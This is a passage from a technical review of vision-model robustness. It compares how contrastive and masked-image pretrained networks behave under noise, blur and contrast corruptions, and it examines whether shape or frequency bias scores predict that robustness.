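Reducing contrast shrinks all non-zero frequencies by the same factor. With $a=0.25$, broad shadows and fine fur both keep a quarter of their strength. Since no frequency becomes weaker relative to the others, this suggests that a frequency bias should not matter. But the change in the pixels, $(a-1)(x-m)$, is a scaled copy of the image, so most of its energy is at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore count reduced contrast as a low-frequency corruption. On that view, it should hurt a network that uses mostly low frequencies.

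For the idealised image, the three corruptions compare as follows:

| Corruption | Share of the change at 22 cycles per image or below |
|---|---|
| White noise | 3% |
| Gaussian blur, 2 pixels wide | 6% |
| Reduced contrast | 67% |

File compression further complicates the contrast case. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as compressed images, and JPEG compression tends to round weak high-frequency components to zero. Lowering the contrast weakens these components, so the stored low-contrast images may also have lost some fine detail. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the corruptions in memory.

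### Filters in front of a ResNet-50

To give networks a known bias, Yin and colleagues placed a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-50. The low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction, and the high-pass filter removed only the very lowest ones. Another network had no filter but trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities:

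| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 69.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 41.8 | 28.3 | 36.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 35.8 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 47.4 |

The noise and blur results match the prediction: the low-pass network does better on both than the unfiltered one, although it is 5.4 points less accurate on clean images. The contrast results support the low-frequency interpretation. On reduced-contrast images, the low-pass filter lowers accuracy by about ten points, and its lower clean accuracy could explain only about half of that drop. The high-pass filter raises accuracy by almost five points. On this evidence, a contrastive network with a low-frequency bias should do worse than a masked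 one when contrast is low.

The trade-off between noise and contrast can be avoided. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes, after removing the brightness and contrast changes from the set. The network's accuracy rose to 58.0% on Gaussian noise and 56.6% on reduced contrast.

Frequency also predicts robustness poorly for some low-frequency disturbances. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency disturbances, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies. Predictions based on frequency are therefore better supported for noise than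 for contrast or fog.

### Noise in narrow frequency bands

Park and colleagues applied a similar test to MoCo v3 and SimMIM. They added random noise to ImageNet images, one frequency band at a time, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Each band was about 11 cycles per image wide, a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency.

Under linear probing, high-frequency noise lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. After fine-tuning, SimMIM still lost more accuracy, but the gap was smaller. These results are the most direct evidence for the frequency half of the hypothesis, because they concern frequencies in the image itself and compare the two networks the hypothesis is based on.

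SimMIM loses more accuracy than MoCo v3 even though its linear probe is less accurate on clean images, so the larger loss is not simply a result of having more accuracy to lose. But a weak classifier often has only a small margin between its top two classes, so a given disturbance can change more of its predictions. The linear probe also uses SimMIM's final layer, which partly serves as a decoder for pixels. Fine-tuning reduces both problems, so the smaller gap that remains is better evidence of a lasting difference.

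The cause of that difference is unclear from this result. MoCo v3 is trained on blurred views, which could teach it to ignore high frequencies regardless of its loss, while SimMIM is trained without blur. Running the same test on a MoCo v3 network pretrained without blur would show how much of MoCo v3's resistance to high-frequency noise comes from the augmentation.

Park and colleagues also treat the noise test as evidence about shape and texture, but this relies on the rule of thumb that high frequencies carry texture.

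### Low-pass images and sensitivity maps

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed frequencies from images to find out which ones a network needs, whereas band noise shows which ones can mislead it. The paper compared ViT-B/16 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks pretrained with masked image modeling were MAE, BEiT and PeCo. PeCo predicts discrete codes, as BEiT does, but its codes are designed to capture more of an image's meaning. All three had 800 epochs of pretraining and the same training recipe.

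MAE was less accurate than BEiT, PeCo and a supervised ViT on low-pass-filtered images, even though it scored 83.6% on intact images, above BEiT (83.2%) and the supervised network (81.8%).

Huang, Dong and colleagues also made sensitivity maps. They used the discrete cosine transform, which, like the Fourier transform, represents an image as a sum of waves. For each wave, they calculated how quickly the classification loss changes with the wave's strength. MAE was more sensitive than the other networks to medium and high frequencies.

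Such a map can mislead because it measures the effect of a small change of fixed size. If a network is equally sensitive to two waves, but one is ten times weaker in real photographs, the weaker wave contributes about a tenth as much to the decision, even though the map shows the two as equal. The filtering test avoids this problem because it removes each wave at its natural strength. MAE stands out in both tests, which makes the conclusion more secure.

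Frequency sensitivity also varies for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured it through the Fourier transform of a network's input gradient and found that it depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. Huang, Dong and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and fine-tuning dataset, which removes two of these sources of variation.

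MAE and BEiT both hide patches, so masking itself can't explain the difference between them. Huang, Dong and colleagues attribute it to the prediction target. To predict raw pixels, a network must encode local texture and even sensor noise, which a discrete code can leave out. SimMIM, the masked network in the band-noise test, also predicts pixels. MAE's targets here were normalized patch by patch, which gives fine detail extra weight.

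The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the prediction target, because BEiT and MAE differ in other ways. BEiT's encoder processes placeholders for the hidden patches, while MAE's does not. BEiT also hides blocks of neighbouring patches, and its codes come from a network trained on 250 million other images. Comparing MAE with a version that predicts BEiT's codes would remove the first two differences. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" tests such a version's accuracy on ordinary tasks, but not its sensitivity to frequency.

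Under very small worst-case perturbations, accuracy was 14.3% for MAE, 25.0% for BEiT, 26.2% for the supervised network and 32.1% for MoCo v3. MAE's lower accuracy than BEiT's is consistent with the two models' frequency sensitivity. Huang, Dong and colleagues suggest that MoCo v3's lead comes from its strong augmentations, so it may be weak evidence about the effect of the contrastive loss.

### MAE on blurred and corrupted images

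If MAE needs high frequencies, blur should damage it badly. In a study of a fine-tuned ViT-Base MAE, Shrivastava and colleagues found only a moderate loss. They blurred images from ten ImageNet classes, 50 per class, at ten settings. The stated blur widths run up to 15 pixels, but the program cut each blur off at a window of 5, 7 or 11 pixels, so the real widths were much smaller. The table gives four of the settings, with the effective width calculated from the window:

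| Window (pixels) | Stated width | Effective width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 89.8% |
| 5 | 9 | 1.4 | 87.4% |
| 7 | 15 | 2.0 | 81.2% |
| 11 | 5 | 2.9 | 80.8% |

The strongest blur halves the strength of patterns at roughly 14 cycles per image and removes nearly everything above 40. MAE still classified four out of five images correctly at this setting, so it can recognise many objects without fine detail. Its accuracy fell by nine points between the mildest and the strongest blur, with most of the drop between effective widths of 1.4 and 2 pixels.

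The loss comes from a minority of images whose features change almost completely under blur, while the features of most images stay nearly intact. At the strongest blur, the average similarity between the features of a blurred image and those of its original was 0.79, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The average was about 0.92 for images that MAE still classified correctly and about 0.29 for those it misclassified.

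This is consistent with the filtering test. Huang, Dong and colleagues found that MAE loses more accuracy than other networks when high frequencies are removed, while Shrivastava and colleagues found that it keeps much of its accuracy in absolute terms. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test another network under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether MAE handles blur better or worse than MoCo v3.

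On ImageNet-C, MAE's accuracy stayed above 75% for many corruptions, including defocus blur, motion blur, reduced contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and all the weather effects. Noise caused a steeper decline. This pattern fits a network that uses fine detail without depending on it entirely, since such a network should lose more accuracy from false detail than from missing detail. But noise may simply be a harder test than blur at the same severity, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a second network.

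The accuracies, above 75% for so many corruptions, are surprisingly high. ViT-Base MAE has a mean corruption error of about 52 on the full benchmark. This score is relative to AlexNet, which misclassifies roughly four in five corrupted images, so 52 corresponds to an average accuracy of just under 60%. The higher figures would be easier to explain if they covered only the ten classes used in the blur test.

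### Overall ImageNet-C scores

*MultiMAE* (2022) compares both families on ImageNet-C. All the networks in the table are ViT-Base models fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images. Lower corruption error is better.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 83.1% | 45.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8% | 46.2 |
| Supervised | 81.8% | 49.7 |
| MAE | 83.3% | 51.6 |

MAE has the highest clean accuracy and the worst corruption error. The other published corruption errors for MAE at this size are similar, at 51.7 from its developers and 52.3 in *Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2023). Its disadvantage of about five or six points against the joint-embedding networks is therefore probably not specific to one evaluation.

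These scores are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they cannot show whether frequency bias causes the 5.4-point gap between MAE and MoCo v3. If the three noise corruptions accounted for the whole gap, MAE's error ratio would have to be 27 points higher than MoCo v3's on those three, on average. If the noise and blur corruptions together accounted for it, the average difference on them would have to be about 12 points.

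Separate results for each type of corruption would also help distinguish the effect of the loss from that of the augmentations. MoCo v3 and DINO train on blur and on changes in brightness and contrast, but not on noise. If their lead were mainly on blur and contrast, that would suggest the augmentations were responsible. A lead on noise would be harder to attribute to the augmentations, though training on blurred views might help there too.

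The training recipe has a large effect on the scores of supervised networks. The supervised ViT-Base in the table scores 49.7, but one that MAE's developers trained with their own recipe scored 45.8, as good as DINO and MoCo v3. This difference of 3.9 points is more than half the gap between MAE and DINO.

MAE's disadvantage also disappears in larger networks. The developers report these mean corruption errors:

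| Network | MAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| ViT-Large | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| ViT-Huge | 33.8 | 41.3 |

MAE was more accurate than the supervised network on clean images at every size, and its lead grew from 1.3 points with ViT-Base to 3.8 with ViT-Huge. Higher clean accuracy may account for part of the improvement under corruption. Predicting pixels does not necessarily lead to poor robustness, and results from ViT-Base may not carry over to larger models.

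Other image-reconstruction tasks seem to produce more robust networks than masking does. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) compared fine-tuned networks on several robustness tests, including ImageNet-C. Networks pretrained to remove noise or blur, raise an image's resolution or fill in missing frequencies were generally more robust than MAE and SimMIM. These tasks train the network to reproduce a clean image from a degraded one, and so to ignore the damage.

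Evidence on contrastive learning is less consistent. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) reports that contrastive networks were more sensitive overall than supervised ones to the 15 corruptions, whereas MoCo v3 beats the supervised network in the comparison above. This may be partly because all networks in that comparison were fine-tuned on labels. SimCLR's few good results were for changes in brightness and contrast, which are among its training augmentations. These results support the view that a contrastive network's behaviour under low contrast depends more on its augmentations than on a frequency bias.

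Newer joint-embedding networks score much higher, but the networks compared differ in more than their training objective. Parmar, in *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained linear classifiers on frozen networks and measured 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C for DINOv2-Giant, against 48.8% for MoCo v3-Large. DINOv2-Giant is larger, was trained on far more data, and adds a masked-patch loss, so the 30-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these.

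### Predictions and results by corruption

The next table compares the expected and actual results for a network that predicts masked pixels. "No matched data" means that no comparison described here tests both families on that corruption under the same conditions.

| Corruption | Prediction, relative to MoCo v3 | Controlled tests | Fine-tuned MAE alone | MAE and MoCo v3 on ImageNet-C, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
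| Noise | Worse | SimMIM loses more than MoCo v3 to high-frequency noise | Steepest decline | No matched data |
| Blur | Worse | MAE loses more than BEiT, PeCo and a supervised ViT to low-pass filters | Above 75% for defocus and motion blur | No matched data |
| Reduced contrast | Ambiguous; better, if the filtered ResNet-50s are a guide | No matched data | Above 75% | No matched data |

The prediction about noise has the best support, because the controlled test compares the two families directly. The blur evidence supports a difference between MAE and other networks, but the main comparison doesn't include a contrastive network. No result here tests the prediction about reduced contrast. The predictions are also untested for DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose results here are either absent or averaged over corruptions. Van Assel and colleagues tested noise and blur separately, but they corrupted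 the pretraining images, so their results concern learning from corrupted data.

### Readout and clean accuracy

Even a full set of scores by corruption would depend on the classifier. Parmar's classifier for MoCo v3-Large included batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature. Removing that layer while keeping the same frozen network raised accuracy under small worst-case perturbations from 6.0% to 11.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points. For the DINOv2 networks, removing the layer reduced robustness. Comparing networks using a single standard classifier could therefore favour one family over the other, although Parmar reports this effect for worst-case perturbations and not for ImageNet-C.

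Clean accuracy can distort comparisons too. One remedy is to divide the loss by the clean accuracy, as in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022):

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

With this measure, the study found that contrastive networks were generally more robust than supervised ones to changes in the test images. These changes included shuffled patches and gamma distortion, which brightens or darkens an image unevenly. At the strongest dark setting, a mid-grey value of 128 out of 255 drops to 8. The researchers chose gamma distortion because, unlike contrast, it is not one of the usual augmentations. This makes it a fairer test of tolerance to altered brightness, but it can't replace the contrast test in ImageNet-C.

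The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained networks with and without Gaussian noise and compared each network's rank in the two lists. They concluded that CLIP networks are more vulnerable to noise than supervised ViTs. Three of their ViT-Base results, with the relative loss added, show how much this depends on rank:

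| Network | Clean | With noise | Relative loss | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 79.2% | 62.2% | 21.4% | up 375 places |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.3% | 67.1% | 21.4% | down 158 places |
| Supervised on a larger dataset, then ImageNet | 84.5% | 71.2% | 15.8% | up 65 places |

The first two networks lose the same share of their accuracy, yet one rises 375 places and the other falls 158. A network's starting rank limits how far it can rise or fall. The third network is a better comparison for CLIP because its clean accuracy is similar, and CLIP loses more accuracy than that network.

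### Normalization constants

Kim, Kawano and colleagues traced much of CLIP's sensitivity to image preprocessing, which normally subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another constant. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the supervised ViTs in the study divide by 0.5, while CLIP divides by about 0.26. Noise of size 0.1 therefore becomes 0.2 in the input to the supervised ViTs and about 0.38 in the input to CLIP.

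Their theorem puts a limit on how far a disturbance $\eta$ can move the output. If $L$ is the most by which the network can magnify a change in its normalized input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the constants used for division, then

$$\lVert F(x+\eta)-F(x)\rVert\le\frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\lVert\eta\rVert$$

For the same $L$, the limit is 1.91 times higher with CLIP's constants, but the theorem does not prove that CLIP is more sensitive. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. A network with correspondingly smaller first-layer weights would produce exactly the same outputs. The constants can affect robustness only through training, for example when fine-tuning starts from weights adapted to a different scale.

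The stronger evidence is experimental. Kim, Kawano and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with three sets of constants and tested them on photographs of cat and dog breeds. The arrows run from clean accuracy to accuracy with noise, in per cent:

| Pretrained network | ImageNet constants | CLIP constants | Constants of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.7 → 58.4 | 91.9 → 70.2 | 93.2 → 77.3 |
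| MAE | 92.7 → 71.9 | 93.4 → 72.7 | 93.3 → 75.2 |
| Supervised ViT | 94.9 → 87.9 | 94.9 → 88.2 | 94.4 → 89.2 |

Changing the constants shifts CLIP's accuracy under noise by 19 points, although repeated runs of some settings varied by about five. Replacing individual blocks of CLIP's weights with those of a supervised network helped much less. The effect of the constants could easily be mistaken for an effect of the pretraining objective, so a fair noise test has to use the same constants for every network.

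However, the constants do not explain MAE's results. They change its accuracy under noise by only about three points, and it stays well below the supervised network with all three sets. On a dataset of aircraft, with constants of 0.5, noise reduced MAE's accuracy from 69.1% to 44.0% and the supervised ViT's from 67.2% to 53.6%. The supervised network had already learned from ImageNet's labels, which may have made it more robust. The experiment did not include MoCo v3 or DINO.

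## Do bias scores predict robustness across models?

If a preference for shape or low frequencies makes a network robust, networks with higher bias scores should do better on corrupted images. Several groups have tested this by measuring bias and robustness in dozens of pretrained networks and correlating the two. The correlation depends heavily on which networks they include.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

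In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture and learned from ImageNet alone. They ruled out even small design changes, such as a different activation function, and ran every test with the same image processing on the same system. The networks therefore differ only in their training:

- 15 come from a series on adversarial training, which uses images altered by small worst-case changes, at strengths from zero upwards
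- 12 used special augmentations
- 10 used improved supervised recipes
- 6 used joint-embedding pretraining
- 3 used stylised images
- the last two are the ordinary supervised network and one with random, frozen filters

The study measured shape bias on cue-conflict images. For low-frequency bias, it kept only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the frequencies in each test image, divided the network's accuracy on these filtered images by its accuracy on the originals, and averaged the four ratios. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.63, which means it keeps 63% of its accuracy on average. High-frequency bias is calculated the same way from images that contain only high frequencies.

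Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness to corruptions. High-frequency bias correlated positively with robustness, the opposite of what one would expect if using fine detail made networks fragile. But most networks score between 0 and 0.02 for high-frequency bias, and the benefit levels off once a network can use high frequencies slightly.

The next table gives rank correlations between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy, calculated from the scores that Gavrikov and Keuper list for each network. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

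| Networks | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | −0.4 |
| Adversarial training series | 15 | −0.9 |
| All except that series | 33 | 0.1 |
| Special augmentations only | 12 | 0.6 |

Shape bias can correlate with low robustness, high robustness or neither, depending on which models are compared. In the adversarial series, shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.72 while ImageNet-C accuracy falls from 40.9% to 28.8%. Clean accuracy also falls, from 75.8% to 54.5%, but relative robustness hardly changes, since every network in the series keeps between 53% and 57% of its clean accuracy under corruption. The correlation of −0.9 between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy therefore mostly reflects the loss of clean accuracy.

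Among the augmented networks, the one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest shape bias (0.52) and the highest ImageNet-C accuracy (59.5%). But a network trained with noise has almost the same shape bias, 0.51, and reaches only 44.4%, while PixMix, which blends training photographs with other pictures, reaches 53.0% with a shape bias of 0.26. Varied augmentation can both make a network less dependent on texture and prepare it for distorted images, so the correlation of 0.6 could arise even if shape bias itself does not improve robustness.

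The correlations for low-frequency bias also have opposite signs, about −0.9 in the adversarial series and 0.7 among the augmented networks. Low-frequency bias correlates with shape bias (r = 0.66), but with large exceptions. For example, the network trained only on stylised images has a shape bias of 0.81 but a low-frequency score of 0.56, which is below the ordinary network's.

### The joint-embedding networks in the set

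The six joint-embedding networks come from four methods, one of which was used at three training lengths. SwAV, the only method not yet described in this report, trains a network to assign two views of an image to the same cluster. All six networks use a classifier trained on top of the pretrained features.

| Network | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Share kept |
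|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.21 | 0.63 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% |
| DINO | 0.18 | 0.44 | 75.3% | 39.6% | 53% |
| SwAV | 0.18 | 0.43 | 75.3% | 41.5% | 55% |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 74.9% | 44.3% | 59% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 0.30 | 0.55 | 68.9% | 37.8% | 55% |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 0.31 | 0.55 | 72.8% | 42.0% | 58% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 0.33 | 0.56 | 74.6% | 43.5% | 58% |

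The contrastive models all have lower low-frequency scores than the supervised network, which fits poorly with the hypothesis of Park and colleagues. MoCo v3 is again more shape-biased than the supervised ResNet-50, yet it performs worse when only low frequencies remain. Gavrikov and Keuper warn against reading this as a general weakness of contrastive learning, because most of the methods they could include are old and newer ones mainly target ViTs. A ResNet-50 may also behave differently from the ViTs that Park and colleagues tested.

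Shape bias does not predict how these networks rank in robustness either. SimCLR v2 has a much lower shape bias than the longest-trained MoCo v3 but slightly higher ImageNet-C accuracy. Training MoCo v3 for ten times as long raises ImageNet-C accuracy by almost six points and clean accuracy by a similar amount, but raises shape bias only from 0.30 to 0.33.

The main set contains no models trained with masked image modeling. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested some ViT-Base models, including MAE and DINO, but show those results only as points in a plot.

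### The critical band

The critical band is the range of frequencies that an observer uses to recognise objects. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured it with a test adapted from research on human hearing and vision.

They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one frequency band at a time. Each of the seven bands is one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. For each band, they found how much noise brings accuracy down to 50% in a choice among 16 categories. They coded the result from 0, if even the strongest noise was not enough, to 4, if the weakest sufficed, and fitted a bell curve to the seven codes. With the bands numbered from 0, and with μ, σ and *A* as the curve's centre, standard deviation and height,

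$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4},\qquad \text{centre frequency}=1.75\times2^{\mu},\qquad \text{peak sensitivity}=2^{A-4}$$

The centre frequency is in cycles per image and the bandwidth is in octaves. If μ is 4, the centre is at 28 cycles. Around that centre, σ = 0.425 gives a band one octave wide, from about 20 to 40 cycles, and σ = 1.7 gives a band four octaves wide, from 7 to 112 cycles.

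The 14 people in the study had an average bandwidth of one octave. The 76 networks ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a ViT-Base, to almost 6, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies that people can ignore therefore disrupts the networks. Networks with narrower bands tended to be more shape-biased. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and all three properties together explained 51%.

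Pooling networks can hide a relation as well as create one. Bandwidth had no significant relation to adversarial robustness across all the networks, but among the adversarially trained ones, those with a wider band were more robust.

Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test on their 48 networks with all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes. They also measured each network's accuracy relative to its score on the grey, low-contrast images without noise, because some networks already fail on those. Networks with narrower bands were more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, although the adversarially trained networks, which have wide bands and low accuracy, make this correlation stronger. Centre frequency did not correlate with anything they measured, and peak sensitivity was close to 1 for most networks.

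The measure is also too coarse for comparing pretraining methods. All six joint-embedding networks have exactly the same band, 4.74 octaves wide and centred on 39 cycles, as do several networks trained with special augmentations, including AugMix and PixMix. ImageNet-C accuracy within this group ranges from 37.8% to 55.3%.

### Correlations over mixed collections

Doshi and colleagues found much stronger correlations over their 86 networks, which mix architectures and training data. They compared the configural shape score (CSS), which counts correctly named anagram pairs, with a version of shape bias adjusted for accuracy on shapes:

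| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Critical-band masking | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Reliance on the object over the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on Fourier phase | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Fourier phase describes where the waves in an image line up and largely determines where the edges are. The noise test covers five kinds of noise at several strengths on photographs from ten classes. CSS accounts for 66% of the variance in the test's results, and shape bias accounts for 38%. The difference between the CSS and shape bias correlations is statistically significant for all four tests.

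The critical-band result is hard to interpret. Doshi and colleagues describe CSS as positively correlated with bandwidth and treat this as a sign of human-like vision, but people have narrow bands. Unless the scale was reversed, networks with high CSS would be less like people in this respect.

The larger problem is that the networks, which range from AlexNet and the BagNets to DINOv2 and SigLIP, also differ in size, training data and general accuracy, each of which could raise both CSS and the noise score. This is a bigger concern for CSS than for shape bias, because any improvement in object recognition can raise CSS, whereas shape bias depends less on overall ability. CSS may be the better predictor partly because it measures overall ability, though clean accuracy alone does not determine it.

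The significance test also assumes that the 86 networks are independent. Many are closely related, such as the same model in several sizes or the same network at several strengths of adversarial training. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than 86, and the p-values are probably too low.

An invented example shows how a collection like this can produce a correlation that would be useless for choosing between similar models. Suppose someone tests three small networks trained on ImageNet and three large ones trained on far more data:

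| Family | Model | Shape bias | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | 20% | 40% |
| Small | B | 25% | 42% |
| Small | C | 30% | 40% |
| Large | D | 50% | 70% |
| Large | E | 55% | 72% |
| Large | F | 60% | 70% |

The correlation between shape bias and robustness is 0.96 across all six models but exactly zero within each family. Shape bias indicates which family a model belongs to, and the family's size and data determine robustness. Shape bias therefore doesn't help in choosing between D and F.

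In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) measured how a network's predictions change as the strengths of an image's frequencies gradually shift towards those of another image, with the phases held fixed. Among 33 CLIP networks, stability under this change predicted accuracy on altered images very well, often with an R² of 0.9 or more. But all 33 were blends of the original and fine-tuned weights of three networks. Over a wider range of models, no measure was consistently the best predictor. Accuracy on unaltered images often predicted accuracy on altered ones, but it did so less well for the CLIP networks, and in tests on small photographs it failed for noise and pixelation.

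### Changing one thing at a time

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reduced the confounding by comparing matched groups drawn from 326 networks. Their robustness score is ImageNet-C accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The arrows run from the comparison group to the changed one:

| Change | Shape bias | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
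| Adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then linear probing | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

The two changes that raise shape bias most are associated with lower robustness, while the other two are associated with higher robustness and hardly affect shape bias. Only the robustness gain from more data comes near statistical significance (p < 0.1), so these figures are better evidence against a strong positive effect of shape bias on robustness than for a negative one. The linear-probing and fine-tuning groups also contain different models, so the readout alone may not explain the reversal between them.

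### Raising shape bias with edge maps

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on stylised images and found that its shape bias and robustness both increased. The most direct test of whether shape bias causes robustness is to increase shape bias in a different way. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, replaced the stylised images with edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with almost no texture.

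They trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the baseline trained first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the differences. The table gives answer counts on 100 cue-conflict images and average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The last column is shape bias, calculated from the counts with the usual formula.

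| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corruption accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% | 22% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% | 94% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% | 75% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% | 90% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% | 93% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% | 63% |

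Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but corruption accuracy fell slightly. The blended images gave the best corruption accuracy, though they produced fewer shape answers than any other altered images. Robustness depended heavily on the method used to raise shape bias, which suggests that shape bias itself is not what protects a network.

Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by shape answers, which makes the edge-map network more shape-biased than the stylised one. The usual formula reverses that order because the stylised network gives almost no texture answers. Their conclusion also holds under the formula. Edge maps raise shape bias from 22% to 75% without any gain in robustness, and the two networks with shape biases of 93% and 94% differ by six points in corruption accuracy.

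A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Corruption accuracy was 58.0% with photographs only, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylised photographs. With 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylised training increased shape answers and lowered corruption accuracy from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as a strong augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Stylisation varies the appearance of a photograph while keeping much of its natural content. Taking styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings, which fits this explanation.

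The experiment shows that, at least for CNNs, a higher shape bias does not necessarily mean higher robustness. Shape could still have some benefit, because edge maps may train a network to rely on thin, sharp lines, which blur removes and noise can resemble, and this could cancel an advantage from using the overall form.

Another of their experiments suggests why bias scores change so easily. They took the network trained on photographs and retrained only the scale and shift values in its normalization layers, leaving its filters fixed. Retraining on blurred images improved its performance on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and retraining on stylised images roughly doubled its shape answers. The network already had features for shape and for blurred objects but gave them little weight, so a bias score may reflect how a network weights its features more than which features it has.

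### Choosing between a contrastive and a masked model

None of these collections includes a matched comparison of a contrastive and a masked ViT on both bias and corruption robustness. The closest evidence is individual scores from Hesse and colleagues, who tested DINOv2 with a linear classifier but the three masked networks after fine-tuning. Hiera is a multi-scale transformer trained to fill in masked pixels, and EVA-02 was trained to predict another network's features for masked patches.

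| Network | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Share kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, supervised | 0.40 | 81% | 66% |
| ViT-Base, MAE | 0.36 | 84% | 71% |
| Hiera-Base-Plus | 0.43 | 85% | 78% |
| EVA-02-Base | 0.34 | 88% | 81% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.49 | 85% | 79% |

EVA-02 has the lowest shape bias of the five networks but keeps the largest share of its accuracy, so choosing a model for high shape bias would have missed the most robust one. MAE is also less shape-biased and more robust than the supervised ViT. In the MultiMAE comparison, MAE was less robust than a supervised ViT, but supervised results depend strongly on the training recipe. The five networks differ in data, architecture and readout, so the table can't be used to rank the pretraining objectives.

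A bias score can help in choosing a model for images with misleading textures, such as drawings or paintings, because a cue-conflict test is close to that task. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate positive correlation between shape bias and accuracy on such images after excluding adversarially trained networks. For noise, blur or low contrast, the evidence does not support choosing MoCo v3 over MAE for its higher shape bias. Testing both models on images with the expected corruption, each with the classifier it will use in practice, is a better way to choose and takes about as much work as measuring the bias.

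## Changing the target, the data or the augmentations

Pretraining the same network twice with one ingredient changed gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished networks, which can differ in data, augmentations and training length as well as in pretraining objective. If masked networks rely on texture because they are trained to predict fine detail, a smoother target should reduce that reliance. If contrastive networks' biases come from blurred and recoloured training views, changing the views should change the biases even with the same loss.

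### Smoothing the pixels that MAE predicts

*PixMIM* removes high frequencies from MAE's target in three steps:

1. A Fourier transform splits each colour channel of the training image into waves.
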